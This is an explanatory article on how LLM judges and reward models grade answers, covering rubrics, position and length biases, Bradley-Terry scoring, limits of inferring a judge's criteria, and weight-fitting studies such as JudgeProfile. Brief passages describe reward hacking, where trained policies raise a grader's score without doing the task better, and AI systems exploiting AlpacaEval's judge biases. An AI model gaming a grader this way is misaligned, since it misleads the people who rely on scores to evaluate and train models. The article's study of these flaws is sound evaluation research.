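# Recovering the criteria an LLM judge actually applies from its scores and verdicts

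## LLM judges and the question of what they reward

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades other models' answers. It receives a question, one or two answers and written instructions, and it returns a score or the name of the better answer. Developers use LLM judges when software can't check the quality of an answer, for example whether an essay is good or medical advice is complete, and human graders are slow and expensive. LLM judges are cheap by comparison. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between 31 cents and about seven dollars per thousand comparisons for five models from that year.

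Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and much of the usual procedure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 and other models grade chat assistants on 80 two-turn questions, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. LLM judges now produce the scores on many benchmarks and supply the reward when developers train new models. Both uses depend on what the judge actually rewards, which is hard to determine from its instructions alone.

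### Scoring one answer and comparing two

In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. Zheng and colleagues asked the judge for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, and told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers side by side and picks one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models (six models make 15 pairs per question, twenty make 190), so single-answer grading is easier to run at scale. But single scores may miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to shift when the judge's underlying model changes.

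An LLM judge's scores and forced choices do not always agree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 29 tasks, 50 times in each format. The judges often picked a winner even when their own average scores barely differed. A forced choice can therefore suggest a preference where there is barely one.

### What a rubric looks like

Six loosely named factors leave the judge to decide a great deal. A rubric is a more exact set of written criteria, with or without weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Here is its rubric, with the wording shortened and the weight the researchers assigned to each label:

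| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula for the total bicarbonate deficit | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends the safe initial dose | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
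| Does not omit the danger of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The judge marks each item yes or no, and the score is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight, here 5.3. An answer that misses only the optional item scores 5.0/5.3, or 0.94. An answer that fails only to recommend the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, which is high for a reply that leaves out what the doctor asked.

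Scoring rules vary between rubrics. The design rules of *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, allow up to ten points per item and deductions of up to ten, and recommend full credit or none over partial credit. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and give one overall rating instead of having item scores added up. Models trained on those ratings did best overall, but nobody knows how much each item counted because the judge weighed the items internally.

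### Reward models

A reward model, the other common kind of grader, is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Developers train it on preference data, meaning records of which of two answers somebody preferred, and it needs no written instructions. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for graders, counts the answer with the higher score as the preferred one. Because a reward model scores each answer separately, the order of the answers cannot affect the result, as it can when an LLM judge compares two answers.

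The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, A should win about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

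### How a score turns into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a grader's scores shape the model being trained, which is called the policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the set-up in the field's standard terms. The text so far is the state, and the next word or word fragment is the action. The reward is missing because nothing in ordinary conversation resembles winning a game, so a grader supplies it.

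In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to the same question (Gunjal and colleagues sampled sixteen), and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as a weight on the update, so a higher score pushes the policy more strongly towards producing that answer again. Many methods compare each answer's score with those of the rest of the group, so an answer that scores 0.81 becomes more likely when the others average 0.6 and less likely when they average 0.9.

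Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so training maximises the reward minus a constant times a measure of how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from that model's. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to ordinary text and limits how strongly any one habit can grow.

These methods reinforce anything that raises the score, whether or not it is a good reason for a high score. If headings raise the score, headings become more common. A policy is reward hacking when it gains reward through features that raise the grader's score without doing the task better. Experimenters have deliberately produced reward hacking to study it.

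### Stated, operative and intended criteria

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to give customers correct answers they can act on. It instructs an LLM judge to choose the more correct of two answers. But the judge tends to choose whichever answer has tidy headings and short bullet points, even when the plainer one is right.

This case involves three sets of criteria. The stated criteria are the grounds for the verdict given in the rubric or the judge's own explanation, which here means correctness. The operative criteria are the properties of answers that actually change the verdict, which are layout and, to some degree, correctness. The intended criteria are what the people who set up the evaluation wanted, which was correct answers that customers can use.

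The stated criteria can also differ from the intended ones. A judge that followed the company's instruction exactly would pass a correct answer that no customer could understand, and an answer without a dose scores 0.81 under the bicarbonate rubric. Making the judge follow its instructions more closely would fix neither case. When a verdict looks wrong, the repair depends on whether the judge departed from its rubric or the rubric doesn't capture what its writers intended.

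An LLM judge could reward tidy layout for a long time without anyone noticing. If careful writers tend to be both correct and tidy, the judge's verdicts will look fine on most pairs, and the error will show only when a tidy wrong answer is compared with a plain right one.

### The familiar biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. Self-preference is a tendency to favour the judge model's own output over equally good output from another model.

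Position bias is a clear early example of LLM judges applying criteria other than the ones they were given. Zheng and colleagues told their judges in the prompt to ignore the order of the answers. When they swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%.

Newer judges are less affected by answer order, though how much less depends on the test. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance in five LLM judges from 2026, against 37 and 21 for two older ones. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, still saw between 24% and 53% of forced choices flip, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Their judges were mostly from 2025 or earlier, had to choose between near-paraphrases of equal length, and usually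 favoured the position next to the source article. Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on position when nothing else separates two answers. Most of the pairs in Lukassen's study had more differences for a judge to use.

Length is harder to interpret because a longer answer may be better, as *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) points out. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, but 57% when all summaries had a length limit. Padding that adds no content is a fairer test. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded such padding in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, while all five 2026 judges showed the opposite length effect. They penalized padding to the point of rejecting the better answer because it was padded.

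LLM judges show less self-preference when their uncertainty is taken into account. A judge that cannot solve a problem may vote almost at random on it, and some of those votes will go to its own wrong answer. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and compared the votes. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty, though some of the effect remains.

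### Why agreement with people does not settle it

The usual evidence that a judge can be trusted is agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues report 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts, against 81% between two humans. Those figures leave out ties, and the study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% excludes the votes that position decided. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between the compared models grew, and when that difference is large, almost any sensible criterion picks the same winner.

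If the more correct answer also had the tidier layout in 85 of 100 pairs, a judge that scored only layout would agree 85% of the time with a human who always picked the more correct answer.

An LLM judge and a human may also agree because they share a bias. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, both humans and LLM judges slightly preferred longer responses, humans a little more so. The designers of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, at first did not control for length or style because humans showed similar biases. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AI systems could later exploit the judge's biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. The judge's high agreement with humans on ordinary answers did not protect the benchmark against answers that pushed one property to an extreme.

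Raw agreement percentages also mislead because they include agreement expected by chance. If two safety judges each flag 5 answers out of 100, and never the same ones, they agree on 90 answers. Two judges flagging at random at the same rate would agree on about 90.5, so Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports high overlap between real judges, with coefficients near zero or negative. An overall figure can also hide differences between criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three LLM judges matched human experts 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30, but individual judges did better on whether a research plan met its requirements (78–84%) than on whether its execution was clear (50–66%).

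Human raters sometimes disagree with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three software-engineering benchmarks that had combined several human ratings into one label. For nearly half the commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, the six raters' scores differed by two points or more on a five-point scale. To compare humans and judges fairly, the researchers scored each human against the pooled ratings of the others. The best judge from each original study fell below this human baseline overall.

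Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's single scores mostly matched its pairwise choices, and concluded that it has a "relatively stable internal rubric". They may well be right, but the match doesn't show what the rubric rewards, because a judge that consistently favored bullet points would also produce matching scores and choices.

Researchers try to recover the criteria an LLM judge applies by fitting weights or a written rubric to its verdicts, although several explanations can fit the same verdicts. They also train a policy on the judge's scores to see which habits it picks up, and change one property of an answer at a time to see whether the verdict changes. Other methods compare the verdicts with the rubric the judge was given and with its own explanations, or examine its internal activations.

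## What a grader's verdicts can and cannot determine

A surrogate is a simpler model or rubric fitted to reproduce a grader's verdicts. People build one either to predict the grader's verdicts on new answers or to identify its operative criteria, in which case the surrogate's weights should show which changes to an answer would change the verdict. Prediction is easy to check by counting how many held-out verdicts the surrogate reproduces. A high count is weak evidence that the surrogate has identified the grader's criteria, because surrogates with very different criteria can reproduce the same verdicts.

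Sometimes it is enough to predict a judge's verdicts without recovering its criteria. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng considered tasks such as driving, where an expert can demonstrate good behaviour but nobody can easily write down how the expert trades off speed against safety. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even though it may never recover that standard. Similarly, a company that wants a cheap copy of an expensive judge, for the same kind of answers, mainly needs the copy to reach similar verdicts. Matching verdicts would not be enough to establish whether the judge rewards length.

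### Three sets of weights, the same winners

Suppose a judge's verdicts on pairs of responses, A and B, depend on length, detail or both, and a researcher wants to know how much each one counts. For each pair, the researcher records how much longer and how much more detailed A is than B. A's score advantage is the length difference times the weight on length, plus the detail difference times the weight on detail. A wins if the total is positive.

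Suppose also that longer answers in the data are always more detailed. The table shows A's advantage under three sets of weights. Only the first two pairs are of the kind found in the data.

| Weights (length, detail) | Leads (+1, +1) | Leads (+1, +3) | Leads (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

All three sets of weights pick A in the first two pairs. They would also agree on every held-out pair of the same kind, so no number of such verdicts could distinguish them. The last pair distinguishes them because A is longer but less detailed. A judge that rewards only length picks A, one that rewards only detail picks B, and one that weights them equally has no preference.

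If A wins, length counts for more than detail, but the verdict doesn't determine how much more. Length and detail weights of (2, 0) and (5, 4) both fit. To choose between them, the researcher needs to know how strongly the judge prefers A.

### Offsets, orderings and useful noise

Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score doesn't change the model's predictions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this constant can differ from question to question, because each comparison is between answers to the same question. Pairwise verdicts therefore cannot show whether a judge would score medical answers lower than coding answers in general.

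Scores are also comparable only where comparisons connect them. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that, for a fixed set of items, the comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A judge that never errs violates this condition because no weaker answer ever beats a stronger one, and the best-fitting gaps between scores then grow without limit.

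A judge's errors can help reveal how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better answer wins more often when its lead is larger, so the win rate reveals the size of the gap. An error-free judge picks the better answer every time, whether the gap is large or small. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that choices with this kind of noise carry information about the sizes of reward differences, while error-free choices reveal only an ordering.

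The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair judged many times, and errors that follow the logistic curve exactly. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps. This is a concern for LLM judges because their repeated verdicts can vary with the order of the answers as well as with how close the answers are in quality.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that each answer has a single score, which may not be true. Under the model, the log-odds of A beating B (the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses) equal the difference between their scores, so the differences around a loop from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores can fit the choices exactly only when this holds for every such loop. In the paper's counterexample, A beats B 52.5% of the time, A beats C 52.5% of the time, and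 B beats C 62.2% of the time. The log-odds are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so the loop adds up to 0.5. Fitting Bradley-Terry anyway, with equal numbers of each comparison, gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first even though A beats both of the others more often than not.

Xing found more loops like this than chance would produce in human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. More data would not fix the fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 when they did not.

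### What the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning prove

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is at least roughly aimed at getting that reward. The central difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal.

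Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown under generous assumptions. The observer knows how often the agent takes each action in each situation, how actions change the situation, how much the agent discounts the future and how random its choices are. The agent prefers better actions but takes every action sometimes. Even then, every reward of this form produces the observed behaviour:

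reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in situation s, λ is the amount of randomness, γ is the discount factor, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the situations that may follow. The term v can be any function of the situation. With 100 situations and five actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers, the behaviour fixes 400 of them, and 100 remain free.

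A judge giving a single verdict has no later steps to plan for, so γ can be set to zero. The reward is then λ log π(a|s) + v(s), where the only unknown is v(s), a constant for each question. This is the same offset that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning is therefore fairly harmless for single verdicts.

The limits of a grader's verdicts matter more when somebody wants to know which part of an answer earned the reward. If a grader gives credit word by word, it could add two points when the answer reaches a certain half-finished draft and take them away at the next word without changing the total for any complete answer. This kind of change is called potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete sequences cannot rule it out, and that these comparisons also leave the reward undetermined in situations that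 never arise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same two limits in a more general mathematical setting.

Another theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that a reward learned in one environment can be almost unconstrained in a second one where the same actions have different consequences. This applies less to text than to robots because, as Sun and van der Schaar note, adding a given word to a given text always produces the same new text. The bigger danger for graders is a change in the kinds of answers they are given.

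### Attributes that occur together

If two attributes always occur together, no analysis of the verdicts can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a lot of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with reward models, using a dataset in which each answer has ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of answers. The reward models were given the answers and the labels but not the ratings.

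When the two attributes were uncorrelated in training, the reward models picked the right winner in 69.3% of new pairs of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.9, they did so in 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have revealed the problem. On pairs where the two attributes tended to conflict, the same increase in training correlation lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so a fairly strong correlation is realistic. Unlimited data would in principle solve the problem here, because the attributes were never perfectly correlated.

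The same thing happens when the standard changes along with the questions. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three designs of reward model on ordinary requests judged for helpfulness and attempts to elicit harmful behaviour judged for harmlessness. When they swapped the standards, all three scored just under 55%, close to guessing. Pooling an LLM judge's verdicts from different rubrics is likely to cause similar trouble if each rubric was applied to a different kind of question.

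A misleading surrogate does more damage when it is used to train a policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that pass held-out tests almost perfectly by relying on irrelevant properties. Training then pushes the policy towards behaviour in which those properties no longer correlate with the relevant ones, and performance drops.

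Pukdee and colleagues offer a way to measure the risk in advance. Their upper bound on the squared error in score gaps is inversely proportional to a quantity they call connectivity. For a weighted sum of attributes, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. In the length-and-detail example, with all leads equal to one unit, connectivity is 0 with no conflicts, 0.2 if one pair in ten is a conflict and 1 if half are, so the bound is five times tighter at half than at one in ten.

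Connectivity seems to matter on real data too, though the evidence is thin. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on four preference datasets and tested them on pairs from one of the four. The dataset with the highest connectivity to the test pairs gave 78.4% accuracy, while two safety-focused datasets with low connectivity but larger score gaps gave 74.0% and 74.8%. But training data from the same source as the test pairs did best, at 82.2%, with less connectivity and the largest gaps. The safety dataset with lower connectivity also did slightly better than the other.

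### Rules that a weighted sum can miss

Suppose a judge rejects any answer that contains a safety breach and otherwise picks the better answer. A researcher fits a weighted sum of quality and safety to its verdicts. If no pair in the data has a quality gap above five points, a penalty of six points per breach reproduces every verdict. But if a new pair contains an answer with one breach that is ten points better than the safe one, the weighted sum scores the unsafe answer four points higher, while the judge rejects it.

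The surrogate might also leave out the safety rule, which is the one the company most needs to know about. If one pair in 200 contains a breach, a surrogate that gets every one of those pairs wrong can still reach 99.5% agreement.

Weighted sums also fit poorly when the value of an attribute depends on the question. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A single weight fitted to both kinds of question won't accurately describe how conciseness is judged in either.

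*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted target weights to reference labels, then gave four LLM judges a rubric containing the six most heavily weighted attributes. With the rubric, one judge, Qwen3.5-4B, agreed with the labels more often, but the weights that best described its choices moved further from the target weights. For all four judges, a weighted sum of their original attribute judgments predicted their choices less well with the rubric than without it. *JudgeProfile* describes fitted weights as a summary of a judge's behaviour and does not claim that the model computes its verdict that way.

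### Indifference or blindness

An LLM judge that passes over a subtle factual error may give accuracy little weight, or it may have failed to notice the error. Xing models this ambiguity for human raters by setting the log-odds of a choice equal to a default tendency plus the product of the rater's attention and the true difference in value. A 50–50 split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters rarely notice. Choices alone cannot separate the three quantities, because any set of true values will fit the data perfectly with some set of default tendencies.

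In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, flaws included. Any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. A judge that always picks the correct answer might reward correctness and choose competently, or it might reward errors and always choose the worst option by its own standard. A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it is, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about rationality that they can't get from behaviour.

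This result matters less for graders because adding an error makes an answer lose under both explanations, so the operative criteria are the same. The theorem limits claims about a grader's underlying goal. The practical problem is telling whether a judge gives accuracy too little weight or cannot spot the error. A clearer rubric may correct the weighting, but it won't help a judge that cannot spot the error. Asking the judge separately which answer is more accurate, as Cao, Liu and colleagues did for 87 attributes, gives some evidence about which problem it has.

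### Data that narrows the possibilities

Graded preferences, such as ratings of how much better one answer is, contain information that choices alone leave out. In the table, the pair with leads of (+1, +3) has the same winner under all three sets of weights, but the advantages are 2, 6 and 4. If the judge's ratings track those advantages, they can separate the weights even though the same answer leads on both length and detail. They can't do so for pairs with equal leads, where every advantage is 2. *ResponseRank* uses preference strength to get better estimates from limited data, but has the same theoretical limits on identification as Bradley-Terry.

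When one answer leads equally on length and detail, its win rate determines only the sum of the judge's weights for the two. Pairs designed to put length and detail in conflict determine the difference. Assume the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If answers that lead by one unit on both win 88% of the time, the two weights add up to 2. If the longer answer also wins 88% of the time when it leads by one unit on length but trails by one on detail, the length weight exceeds the detail weight by 2. The length weight is therefore 2 and the detail weight is 0.

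Observing behavior under the same reward in different settings can have a similar effect. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or even under two discount rates, determines the reward up to a constant. For a judge, the nearest equivalent is a second set of questions in whose answers the attributes correlate differently, for example questions with a strict word limit, where extra detail cannot add length.

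All of these designs still depend on the researcher having listed the right attributes. If the longer answers in the conflict pairs also have more headings, a judge that rewards headings will look as if it rewards length. This is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for interventions, in which the researcher changes one property of an answer and keeps the rest the same, including properties nobody thought to measure. Adding detail at constant length gives leads of (0, +1) and advantages of 0, 2 and 1 under the three sets of weights. The inference depends on the edit changing only the intended property, and an edit that adds detail can easily change the tone as well.

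## Fitting weights to a judge's choices

Psychologists used regression to study the judgement of human experts decades before LLM judges existed. The method is called policy capturing or judgement analysis. A researcher gives an expert, such as a doctor, a series of written cases that vary in a few pieces of information, or cues, and records the expert's rating of each case. A regression of the ratings on the cues then gives each cue a weight. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* traces the theory to Brunswik's lens model, which Hammond and others developed. The lens model uses the same cues to predict both the expert's judgement and what actually happened to the patient, so a researcher can check whether the expert relies on the cues that predict the outcome.

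When researchers also asked experts how much each cue counted, the answers often differed from the fitted weights. The fitted weights can still be quite stable. Kirwan and Currey, in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 written cases twice, a year apart. The two sets of judgements correlated at 0.70, while those predicted by the regression models correlated at 0.83, presumably because a regression smooths out some of the noise in individual ratings. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, notes that a linear model can predict physicians' judgements accurately without necessarily indicating what they were thinking.

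Studies of LLM judges use much the same method as policy capturing, in which the researcher often writes the cases and can vary the cues systematically. But the LLM studies mostly use existing answers, in which length, detail and correctness vary together, so several sets of weights may fit the verdicts about equally well.

### Perceiving a difference and giving it weight

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues divide a verdict into two parts. Perception is how a judge compares two answers on a single attribute, such as which one is more detailed. Prioritisation is how much each of those comparisons counts towards the overall choice. The two parts come together in a logistic regression:

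P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each d is +1 if the judge finds more of an attribute in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B, and 0 if it gives no clear direction. Each w is the weight on the corresponding attribute, and b allows for a general tendency to pick A.

Suppose b is zero and answer A is less correct than answer B but more detailed and empathetic. The table shows three invented judges. Judges 2 and 3 have identical weights, but judge 3 doesn't detect that A is less correct.

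| Judge | Differences it perceives (correctness, detail, empathy) | Weights | Total | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, +1, +1) | (1.2, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.1 | 52% |
| 2 | (−1, +1, +1) | (2.0, 0.5, 0.2) | −1.3 | 21% |
| 3 | (0, +1, +1) | (2.0, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 | 67% |

Judges 1 and 2 detect the same differences but disagree because they weight them differently. Judge 3 is the most likely of the three to choose the worse answer, even though it gives correctness as much weight as judge 2 does. From its verdicts alone, it would appear to give the most weight to detail and empathy.

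To measure the two parts separately, Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and gave them to 21 LLM judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair. In separate calls, it also judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour. They asked every attribute question twice, with the answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. They recorded an answer as having more of an attribute only if the judge chose it both times.

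### Where judges agree and where they don't

Two judges agreed on which answer had more of an attribute in 85.9% of comparisons when they picked different winners, and in 91.9% when they picked the same one. These figures exclude two very small judges that chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. In one pair of answers about the best home workout routine, answer A recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer because people differ, while answer B lists exercises. Eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent reading found A more insightful.

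Cao and colleagues call this pattern hidden consensus, and they saw it in people too. In 21 cases, seven human raters agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons, although the researchers had picked those cases because the LLM judges disagreed on them.

The consensus depends heavily on discarding unclear comparisons. When the judges' winners differed, both judges gave a consistent direction in only 22% of the possible attribute comparisons. With one reading of each attribute instead of two, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.7% agreement on winners. If "no clear direction" counts as an answer, judges agree less about attributes than about winners, with kappas of about 0.43 and 0.49 respectively. Two judges rarely give opposite directions when both find a clear difference, but they often disagree about whether there is one.

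Agreement is also uneven across attributes. These figures cover all 21 judges:

| Attribute | Agreement when judges pick the same winner | Agreement when they pick different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Level of detail | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

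Judges that pick different winners still agree about which answer is wordier, but they agree much less about which is correct. Perhaps they perceive correctness differently and so reach different verdicts. There may also be a halo effect, where a judge that likes an answer for other reasons then calls it more correct. Regression can't separate these explanations, and a halo effect would inflate the weight on correctness. Judges tend to disagree more about the attributes with the largest weights. When they pick different winners, their agreement averages 76.8% in the top quarter of attributes by weight and 87.1% in the bottom quarter.

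Even so, perception doesn't seem to explain every disagreement. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges had at least 20 clear attribute readings in common and agreed on all of them, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when at least one reading conflicted. With at least 40 shared readings, the 14.5% drops to 7.5%, though the stricter condition also selects different pairs of answers. Different priorities may account for some of the remaining disagreement. But the readings record only which answer has more of an attribute, not how much more, and some of the disagreement could be noise because each judge gave its overall verdict only once.

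### Stable weights that differ between judges

The fitted weights predict about 82% of the judges' overall verdicts on pairs left out of the fit. When Cao and colleagues split a judge's verdicts in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of weights matched closely, with an estimated reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 for the full data. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of 0.609. Weights fitted to simulated judges with identical true weights had an average correlation of 0.944, so most of the difference between the real judges is not estimation error.

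The next table shows the largest positive weights for six of the judges. For this fit, the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute readings with the majority reading of 19 judges, so that all the weights apply to the same inputs.

| Judge | Largest weight | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Instruction adherence (0.52) | Strategy quality (0.41) | Correctness (0.33) |
| Kimi-K3 | Instruction adherence (0.41) | Strategy quality (0.36) | Correctness (0.34) |
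| Qwen3.5-27B | Calibration (0.41) | Strategy quality (0.40) | Instruction adherence (0.38) |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Calibration (0.41) | Strategy quality (0.39) | Factual accuracy (0.35) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Constraint satisfaction (0.31) | Strategy quality (0.29) | Empathy (0.29) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Formatting (0.23) | Empathy (0.21) | Strategy quality (0.19) |

Most of these are attributes people would want a judge to reward. Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness, and Mistral's largest weight is on formatting, which looks like the layout bias a developer would want to catch. Mistral also ran with an extra default system prompt, which may account for part of its profile.

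With the shared readings, the weights still differ between judges (an average correlation of 0.575) and predict verdicts almost as well as before. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges have different priorities. It is some evidence, but when the readings are shared, a difference in perception can also appear as a difference in weights. If most judges spot an error and judge 3 in the invented example does not, a fit on the majority's readings will give judge 3 a low weight on correctness, because its verdicts don't respond to errors recorded in those readings.

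Another test suggests that how a judge perceives the attributes matters more than how it weights them. Using a judge's own readings and weights, the model predicted 82.2% of that judge's verdicts in the data used for fitting. Substituting another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9%, and substituting different attribute readings lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two swaps aren't equal in size, so the comparison can't establish which matters more.

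The size of any one weight is less reliable than the overall accuracy. When shared readings replace the judges' own, the mean weight on harmfulness goes from −5.71 to −2.54, in units of a judge's average weight. The weight on calibration, roughly how well an answer's confidence matches its reliability, rises from 1.92 to 3.26. Prediction accuracy barely changes. Many of the 87 attributes overlap (depth, detail, completeness and informativeness, for example), so the regression can move weight from one to another with little loss of accuracy. This supports Cao and colleagues' caution that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation."

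Estimating reproducible weights also takes a lot of data. Within single datasets, the split-half values ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, with the lowest on a dataset of 807 pairs. A company with a few hundred verdicts from its own judge probably could not estimate 87 weights well enough to interpret them, and would do better to test a short list of attributes that it has reason to suspect affect the verdicts.

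### Giving a judge new weights

If part of the problem is how a judge combines its attribute readings, changing the weights should help without changing the judge. Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping each judge's readings and fitting new weights to each dataset's reference labels, which came from human preferences, AI preferences or benchmarks. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and it rose for all 21 judges.

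Much of the gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. In the sampled pairs, the correct choice is a plain answer and the wrong one is more elaborate and formatted. The longer answer is correct in only about 4% of them. Weights that penalise length and formatting can therefore do very well, and agreement on this dataset rose by 29 percentage points. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. Some of this remaining gain may come from extra measurement, since the reweighted judge uses 174 attribute calls per pair and the original verdict uses one call.

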